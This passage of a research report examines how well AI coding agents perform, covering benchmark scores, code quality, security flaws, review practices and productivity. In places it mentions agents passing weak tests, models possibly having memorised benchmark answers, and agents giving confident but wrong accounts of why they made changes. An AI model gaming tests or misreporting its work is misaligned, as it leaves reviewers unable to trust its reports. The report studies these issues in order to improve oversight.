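Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* measures the gap between working code and good code more directly. It reports a basic solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" one on the same 100 tasks, which require agents to follow the conventions of an existing codebase. Opus 5.5 has a basic rate of 61.8% and a tasteful rate of 39.3%, and GPT-6 Astra has 60% and 36.8%. If every tasteful solution also counts as a basic one, more than a third of each model's working solutions fail the stricter standard. These models still show the gap that METR found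 in 2025's models, although the tasks and standards are different.

Acceptance rates in real projects are much higher. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, cite a count by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactoring changes in its sample, which were meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. In these cases people chose which changes to submit and could revise them after feedback, as they would under the proposal. However, a merge is weaker evidence of quality than METR's reviews. Many of the merged refactoring changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a tool that flags likely faults, often while removing old ones. A few introduced security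 warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

Rejections are also imperfect evidence of poor work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed some AI-written changes because they did not build or did not fix the problem, but closed others because they broke the project's policy on AI or looked AI-written. Most got no comment. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept an AI-written change without more explanation, even when it had passed all the automatic checks. For refactoring, 146 reviewers rated the AI's version lower than a person's and 21 rated it higher. METR's reviewers did not know who had written the code, so prejudice against AI-written code cannot easily explain its results.

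### A million lines with none written by hand

Maintainers judge an agent's work against code and habits that people have built up over years, but one team at OpenAI started without any. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team opened an empty repository in late August 2025 and let nobody write code by hand. Codex wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product, as did outside testers. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

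Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. When it failed at something, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build that too. Most of their work went into what programmers call a harness, the instructions, tools and checks around a model:

- **Instructions.** One long file of instructions failed, because it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to documents in the repository. Decisions from chat threads had to go into those documents as well, since Codex could not find them anywhere else.
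- **Design.** The engineers divided each area of the product into fixed layers and decided which layers could depend on which. Automatic checks enforced this, and their error messages told the agent how to correct the code.
- **Testing.** People could not test the product by hand as fast as Codex changed it. The team therefore let Codex start its own copy of the application, operate it in a browser and read its logs.
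- **Cleaning up.** Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. For a time the engineers spent every Friday removing "AI slop". Later they wrote down their rules and set agents to look for violations regularly and submit small corrections, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

The engineers still decided what to build and how to organise it, as the proposal recommends. But they left much of the checking to agents, which reviewed each other's pull requests, and human review was optional. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request. That works out to over 2,000 lines per engineer per day, which is more than anyone could read carefully.

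The tenfold figure is the team's own estimate, and no second team built the product by hand for comparison. The estimate also assumes that people would have needed a million lines, when they might have built the same product with much less code. By the formula in the first section, a tenfold gain requires at least nine tenths of the work to get faster. Faster implementation alone could hardly achieve this, but here agents also did most of the testing, review and documentation.

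Epoch AI, an outside research group, studied a different OpenAI project, the public code of Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged pull requests. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours of work. That suggests gains of three times or more on some days, but by this measure such days were still uncommon in June 2026.

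In *Harness Engineering*, published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler (2026) welcomed OpenAI's account but criticised it for describing only measures to keep the code tidy and maintainable, and none to verify that the product behaved correctly. She also pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her first criticism is a little too strong, because Lopopolo does describe agents reproducing bugs and recording videos of the corrected behaviour. But OpenAI's article has no figures for faults that reached users, so it is hard to say how good the million lines of code are.

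Böckeler also doubted that the method would transfer easily to older software. The team got reliable work from Codex by restricting how it could build things, and adding such restrictions to an old codebase with many inconsistent styles may not be worth the effort. Lopopolo agrees that other projects should not expect the same results without a similar investment. He adds that nobody yet knows how the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold up over several years.

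### Building on earlier work

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this on a smaller scale in *SlopCodeBench*. They wrote 36 problems and divided each into several stages, for a total of 196. At each stage, the agent receives a new piece of specification and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and then support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only what the program must do, and the agent never sees the tests.

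No agent got through every stage of any problem. The best of the 15, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so a single early mistake can make every later stage fail. When only each stage's new tests are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. It passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of stages. Much of the shortfall therefore came from error handling and cases that the specification did not spell out.

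Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far complexity piles up in a few large functions, which they call erosion. They start with a function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through it, which rises with every "if" and loop. They then give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 16 and five 25-line functions, each with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 160/260, or about 0.62.

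Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity, the share of wasteful or duplicated lines, was 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the human projects. Erosion also increased in 53% of the human projects. The paper reports that it grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but each agent step was a whole new feature, while each human step was a single commit, which can be tiny.

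Simple instructions made the code much tidier. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage. Telling the agent to write a plan first had a similar effect.

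Newer models have barely raised the main score on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra passes all tests at 32 stages (16.3%), compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Its code is much less verbose, with a verbosity score of 0.16, but its erosion score is 0.56.

In the SlopCodeBench experiments, nobody looked at the code between stages. Under the proposal, a person would see a 240-line main function and ask for a better structure. SlopCodeBench therefore mostly shows what happens when people keep the specification but leave both design and implementation to the agent. OpenAI's team, which had settled on a design and enforced it automatically, reported that the structure held for five months.

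He and colleagues looked for similar effects in real projects. They searched for configuration files from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and found 806 open-source repositories that had adopted it. They then compared how each project changed after adoption with how similar projects that had not adopted Cursor changed over the same months. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months this gain had disappeared. Warnings from a tool that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

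Warnings rose largely because the projects had more code. Complexity was still about 9% higher after the researchers allowed for size and pace of work, so Cursor probably did make the code somewhat harder to follow. He and colleagues estimate that higher complexity slows later work, but that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain in speed. Most of the slowdown more likely happened because many developers lost enthusiasm and used Cursor less. They still worked faster in months when they were adjusting its configuration. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new and its models were far weaker than today's, so these effects may be much larger or smaller now.

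### Security flaws

A program that does everything its users want can still have security flaws, such as letting a stranger read their messages. Estimates of how often AI-written code has such flaws vary widely, mainly because researchers examine different things. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models and found flaws in 55.8% of the results, from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The worst category was integer arithmetic, at 87%. All seven models are older or smaller than today's best. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of samples failed, with no improvement in newer and larger models. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who found at least one recognised type of weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had credited to AI, with the highest rate in Python. The 12.1% figure is probably lower than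 those in the other tests because many ordinary files do nothing that an attacker could exploit.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which examines developers' real sessions with coding agents, ran the same security scanner on all the commits it compared. Vibe-coded commits introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of commits by people alone and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. This implies that the rate for shared commits was only about 20% above the human rate. The result favours keeping people involved in the code, but the developers chose when to vibe code and may have done so on projects where they cared less about security. Some of the patterns a scanner flags are also harmless. The gap between people and AI also varies by programming language, and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found it widest in Java.

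Agents could also spread flaws that people wrote. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes how an agent reads the surrounding code to learn a project's conventions, and so can model a new function on an insecure one. OpenAI's team saw Codex copy poor patterns in this way, though Lopopolo's examples involve untidy code rather than security flaws.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how serious an unnoticed flaw can be. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that he had written none of the code and had only a vision of the architecture, which AI turned into a product. In early February, the security company Wiz reported that anyone could read and change the site's database. Every visitor could see a database key in the web page. This is normal with the database service Moltbook used, and safe as long as the owner also sets rules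 about which records each user can access, but Moltbook had no such rules. The exposed data included private messages, 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million keys to agents' accounts. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

The site's features worked, so trying them out would not have revealed the problem. Somebody had to know the rules were necessary and check that they existed. A person writing the code could also have forgotten them, but would at least have had to read some of the database service's instructions.

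### How reliable the scores are

Most of these results depend on benchmarks, and the benchmarks have faults. OpenAI stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified because of flaws in its design and evidence that models had seen the answers in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of this second benchmark, in which an automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

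In some tasks, the tests require details that are missing from the instructions, or check requirements that nobody could reasonably guess. In others, the instructions lead agents towards the wrong behaviour. These faults lower good agents' scores. But some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes, and the engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The errors do not simply cancel out. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, or by guessing unstated requirements or remembering published answers.

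METR's study used SWE-bench Verified, so the models may have seen some of the real fixes. Maintainers might therefore accept even fewer of their solutions to new problems. Newer tests try to keep models from seeing the fixes. For example, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent that looks up the solution online gets a zero for that run.

Removing every vague task from a benchmark would make it less like everyday work. A benchmark needs instructions that determine what counts as correct, but ordinary requests, like the one to let customers cancel an order, leave important decisions open. An agent could do very well on a fully specified benchmark and still guess badly about those decisions at work.

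With those reservations, these were the results of three leading models in late 2026, using each model's best listed run:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin benchmark, tasks solved | 75.3% | 70.7% | 73.7% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | 61.8% | 60.0% | 57.9% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | 39.3% | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| SlopCodeBench, new stage only | 29.6% | 31.6% | 27.6% |
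| SlopCodeBench, all stages so far | 14.3% | 16.3% | 13.3% |

Scores vary far more between tests than between models. The first row comes from the makers of the programming language Kotlin, who test agents on realistic Kotlin tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) on tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. On SWE-bench CLI, another of Snorkel AI's tests, which requires changes to several files at once, the top score is only 16.6%, achieved by Opus 5.5. A team deciding what to delegate would learn more by giving an agent some of the team's own recently finished tasks. The team already knows what the result should look like, and if its code is private, the answers are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

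## How people check code they did not write

A team that tries an agent on a task it has already finished can compare the agent's code with its own. With a new task, the team has no code to compare against, so someone has to check whether the agent's code is correct. The proposal to split software work into specifying and coding omits this check, even though the proposal's safety depends on it.

As an invented example, suppose a team merges 20 changes a week, 20% of them contain a fault, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults. On average, 0.8 faults a week reach users. With agents, the team produces 60 changes a week of the same quality. If the reviewers hurry and catch only 60% of the faults, 4.8 a week reach users, six times as many. To stay at 0.8, they would have to catch 93%. Unless agents make fewer mistakes than people, a team that uses them to produce more changes has to catch a larger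 share of the faults to keep the number reaching users from rising.

People use four main methods, often together:

| Method | What it requires | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every line | The change, its purpose and knowledge of the surrounding code | Poor structure, unneeded code | Subtle faults, effects elsewhere in the system | Faster than the number of lines |
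| Judging by evidence | Tests, logs and a running copy of the program | Wrong behaviour in the cases tried | Cases nobody tried, poor structure | With the number of behaviours that matter |
| Review by other agents | The change, the specification and written project rules | Common mistakes, departures from a plan | Unwritten knowledge, faults the agents share | Computing grows with the code, human work with the comments |
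| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement and a proof | Any departure from the statement | Mistakes in the statement | Human reading grows with the statement, computing with the proof |

### Reading every line

Reading the code is the best way to find problems that do not show up when people use the software. A reader can see that one function has grown to 240 lines, or that the agent has added something nobody requested. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many fixes that had passed every test.

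Readers are less dependable with subtle faults. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most with heavy review loads, and surveyed another 2,590 there. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed one problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed the fault only after merging the change. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they came across subtly incorrect code more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. AI-written code can also look better than it is, and some of the developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) wrote that its polish makes reviewers less careful.

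Large changes are disproportionately hard to read because a reviewer has to understand how the changed code interacts with everything else, as a developer who reviews changes to a million-line project explains in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*. Ten changed functions form 45 possible pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Most pairs do not interact, so the effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs, but even plain reading takes a long time. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need nearly seven hours to read the roughly 2,000 lines that each engineer merged per day in OpenAI's million-line project.

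A reviewer who asks an agent for a correction has to read the change again, because the agent may have altered something else as well. Two developers mentioned this in interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study of 17 experienced users of coding agents. Another interviewee had released a feature in Go, a language they did not know a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but a reviewer so new to a language may not be able to tell good code from bad.

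Asking an AI to explain the code may not save effort either. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found in an experiment that AI help increased people's workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. The paper attributes the increase to people having to check what the AI told them as well as understand the code.

### Whether reviewers stop paying attention

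*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

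Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. But equally careful reviewers would also write fewer comments if the code got better. The agents received updates during 2025, and nobody measured whether their code improved. One result that supports habituation is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date, which is hard to explain by better models. Even so, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes in their latest reviews, so most were not simply approving everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) searched the same data for signs of fading attention in the wording of reviews and found that four simple measures, including one of technical detail, barely changed.

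Reviewers report fatigue. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% found review more draining than before AI, while 24% disagreed. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Only 9% of those invited took part, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The workload can be heavy, as it was for one team discussed in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), whose six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey also reported some improvement: 47% said that pull requests now lacked a useful description less often, compared with 20% who said more often.

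### The grey-box approach

People who cannot read all the code can judge it by what it does. Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel company Agoda, calls line-by-line reading the "white box" approach and releasing AI-written code almost unchecked the "black box" approach. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven't Sped up Delivery*, he prefers a "grey box" approach, in which an engineer writes a precise specification with testable conditions, then examines evidence that the result meets them. The engineer who approves the change remains responsible for it.

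For the shop that wants to let customers cancel orders, the evidence could include a test for each decision, a video of a cancellation, and a log showing that the payment provider received exactly one refund request. A 5,000-line change may need no more evidence than a 500-line change that does the same job. But the number of behaviours to check multiplies as options combine, so three order states, two payment methods and an optional discount make 12 cases.

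The main weakness of evidence such as test results is that it covers only what somebody thought to measure. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents changed in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines. An agent can therefore truthfully report that all existing tests pass even when none of them ran the code it changed.

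*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a similar gap in changes meant to make software faster. The researchers re-ran 30 changes that projects had already merged, and 18 delivered the intended speedup. The tests submitted with the changes could not have shown which ones worked. Nearly half of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover.

Agents can fill some of these gaps by writing more tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that agents had already fixed. The tests the agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. That is a good reason to ask for tests, but the experiment measured how well they catch later changes to the code, not whether they would reveal that the agent had misunderstood the task.

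### When tests share the code's mistakes

Suppose the shop's specification reads, "When a customer cancels an item, refund its price." A customer orders a $40 item and a $60 item, pays $80 after a $20 discount code, and then cancels the $60 item. The agent's code refunds $60, so the customer gets the $40 item for $20. The shop would have preferred to spread the discount over both items and refund $48, which is 60% of what the customer paid.

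The agent's test cancels a $60 item and expects a $60 refund, so it passes. A second agent or a person reading the same sentence may well write the same test, because the sentence does not mention discounts.

An agent that writes its tests after the code can introduce another kind of error. Suppose the specification does include the rule for spreading the discount, but an arithmetic mistake makes the code refund $52. If the agent runs the code and records the answer as the expected result, the test will pass only if the refund is $52. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026), tests that language models wrote after faulty code detected faults only 14% of the time, significantly less often than tests written independently of the code. Writing the tests first avoids this problem, but it doesn't fix a specification that leaves out the discount rule.

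*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) measured how often bad fixes passed AI-generated tests in an experiment with older models. Of 229 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 50 failed a separate set that the researchers had held back. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models wrote better tests when given a written description of the intended behaviour, but the tests were still unreliable.

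It helps to test a rule that does not come from the doubtful sentence, such as "no customer should get back more than they paid." If the customer cancels the two items one after the other, the agent's code breaks this rule by refunding $100 on a payment of $80. In property-based testing, a person states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates many inputs to search for one that breaks it. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, discusses deriving such tests from specifications in SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026).

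The tool will find the shop's mistake only if it tests orders with discounts, and somebody has to think of the rule. The rule also doesn't determine the fair refund for each item, since refunding $60 for the first and $20 for the second would satisfy it.

### Review by other agents

Developers can have a second agent review a change instead of reading it themselves. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 102 Reddit threads about supervising coding agents and found that developers handed over review more than any other part of supervision. Some used models from different companies because each misses different problems. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single reviewer checking for all three tended to give generic advice.

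Most users think AI code review helps. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it made their reviews better and 4% said it made them worse. But 54% said that at least half the time, the AI's comments did not catch all the important problems. A plausible but mistaken comment can also do damage if it leads the author to change working code.

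People who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. AI review may still save time, since overloaded people have more reason to try it. The time saved on reading may also go into checking the AI's comments, which respondents often found too long or too numerous.

Adding more agents helps less if they overlook the same things. If two agents each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. If half of each agent's misses are faults that neither can detect, and the rest are independent, about 11% get past both. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs generated separately often had the same underlying fault, even when they failed on different inputs. The models tested included small, older ones, so the degree of overlap may be different today. One developer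 interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the answer more if they agree. This is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* objects that using an agent to review code only shifts the problem to the reviewer, because somebody still has to tell it unambiguously what the program should do. The objection holds for the discount. But an agent doesn't need a complete specification to notice that a program crashes on an empty order or displays a password, and human reviewers spend a lot of time on such mistakes.

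### Proofs that nobody has to read

The most reliable method is a proof that a computer checks. Somebody writes down in a formal language what must be true of the code, a person or an AI writes a proof, and a program called a proof assistant checks that every step follows.

An extreme case of code too long for one person to read is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days in 2026. The proof is 13 million lines long and written in the language Lean. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than 20 working years to read it.

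Nobody has to check the proof by hand, because Lean checked the steps and another program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. People only need to make sure that the statement and the definitions it uses, such as the definition of a power, mean what they should. A bad definition among the others the agents wrote could have stopped them from finishing the proof, but it could not have made the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement does not depend on those definitions.

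The proof assistant has to be sound as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. One of Lean's text functions gave different answers in its logical definition and its compiled code. This produced a contradiction, which can be used to prove anything. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, and the bogus proof needed an extra axiom that trusts compiled code. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, so the extra axiom is easy to spot. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

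Most software has no equivalent to the statement of Fermat's theorem, which mathematicians have agreed on for centuries and which will never change. To prove that its cancellation feature is correct, the shop would have to express every decision about cancellations formally and describe how the warehouse and the payment provider behave. This specification might be nearly as long as the program, and the shop would have to revise it whenever it changed its delivery fees.

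Proof is more practical for selected parts of a program. A rule such as "refunds never exceed the payment" is short and unlikely to change, and a proof would cover every possible order, while tests cover only some. Compilers are good candidates too, because a compiled program should behave exactly as its source code specifies. But a verified program can still have faults in the parts that the proof does not cover. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that random testing of two verified compilers built by coding agents found problems for other agents to repair.

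### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers did much of their supervising before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and revising its plan. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they relied on shortcuts. Many treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, although agents often depart from their plans. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification, nobody would need to look at the code.

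Park and colleagues also watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. While the agent was busy, some planned the next task, and one said they might just watch YouTube. Developers often reviewed the code in several rounds. One checked the tests first and then tried the feature by hand. Another said a plan could not capture everything they wanted, so they completed the specification during review by looking for differences between the result and what they intended.

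Both studies are small. In the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Neither study measured how many faults the shortcuts let through.

People can't fully rely on an agent's explanation of its own work. One interviewee said agents were wrong about their reasons 10% of the time but still sounded confident. Another checked whether the changes matched the agent's stated reasons, but this helps little if those reasons are wrong.

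### Teams that read everything and teams that have stopped

StrongDM, a security software company, has a team that forbids people to write or review code. The company's own account, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), describes agents that work from specifications and scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) calls this approach the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, a term from Dan Shapiro. According to jmason.ie (2026), StrongDM often stores the scenarios outside the codebase and likens them to a holdout set, the data that researchers hide from a model during training so that they can test it fairly. Keeping the scenarios separate makes it harder for an agent to fit its code to the tests, but it does not help if the scenarios contain the same misunderstanding as the specification.

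The main argument for giving up line-by-line reading is that people cannot keep pace with agents. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, recommends that people improve the agent's instructions and automatic checks instead. A reviewer can correct one bad function, but a better check can prevent the same mistake in every later one. Morris still thinks code quality matters, since agents also work faster in a tidy codebase.

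Supporters of full delegation also compare agents to compilers, whose output few programmers read. Valentina Servile rejects the comparison in Thoughtworks' *Should we still design code for humans?* (2026), because a compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent may build the same feature differently each time. The lack of a definition of a correct result seems a bigger problem than this variation. A programming language's rules determine what the compiled program should do, but nothing in the shop's request determines how to handle discounts, so an agent could make the same wrong $60 refund every time.

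Servile's other reasons for reading code are stronger. She argues that agents let a codebase deteriorate as they add features, and that people can judge whether two parts belong together only by looking at the code. She has had to do this almost every day on critical systems that handle customers' transactions. Reading also limits comprehension debt. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues approves every line because co-workers make decisions that depend on that person knowing exactly how the code works. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, an operating system project, require human review of every change.

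Another objection to StrongDM's method concerns accountability. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the replicas of outside services that the agents used for testing. A replica can also contain the same mistake as the code. For example, if both wrongly allow warehouse orders to be cancelled at any time, the tests will not catch the error.

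None of these accounts compares how many faults reach users with and without human reading. Many developers already read code more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees lets agents "run wild" on prototypes, and 36% of those who answered Newman and colleagues' question about managing attention adjust it to the risk of a change. The shop could skim the code that styles the cancel button and read the refund code line by line. This is sensible, but somebody has to recognise the risk. That is hardest when the problem is something missing, like Moltbook's access rules, because the reviewer has no faulty line to find.

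## What happens to a team's output

Checking takes up part of the time that faster coding saves, so a team may write far more code without finishing much more software. Across studies of single tasks, individual developers and whole companies, the gains so far are large in the amount of code people write and much smaller in the amount of software they finish.

### METR's two trials

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers nevertheless believed that AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

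The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR's February 2026 update, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

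METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

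Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

Some developers also failed to finish the tasks they had to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

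In METR's May 2026 survey, 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, estimated how AI affected their own work. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of the gain in value were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Respondents said they had already been producing 1.3 times as much value in March 2025, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown among other people at about that time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains.

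METR's May 2026 note on task substitution illustrates why speed and value differ, using the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes eight of them in the same four hours. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.

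If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between these figures. Before AI, the four extra pull requests were each worth less than an hour of the engineer's time, or the engineer would have written them instead of the documents. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Such jobs inflate any count of code output.

### From lines of code to releases

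Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through three generations of tools: autocomplete, as sold in 2022; agents that work alongside a developer who supervises them; and agents that work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. The researchers identified users from Microsoft's internal records and from traces in public code, such as the configuration files that Claude Code reads.

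They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A comparison group from the same year would have included people who used AI without leaving a trace. These were the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
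| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects from different groups of people, including autocomplete users from 2022, so nobody observed developers writing 17 times as much code. The decline down each column is more informative. Supervised agents raised the number of lines by 741% but releases by only 20%.

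People may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make any tool look useful. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, and on Docker, a tool for packaging software. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect. Docker raised commits by 23%, which may reflect its own usefulness, while supervised agents raised them by 109%.

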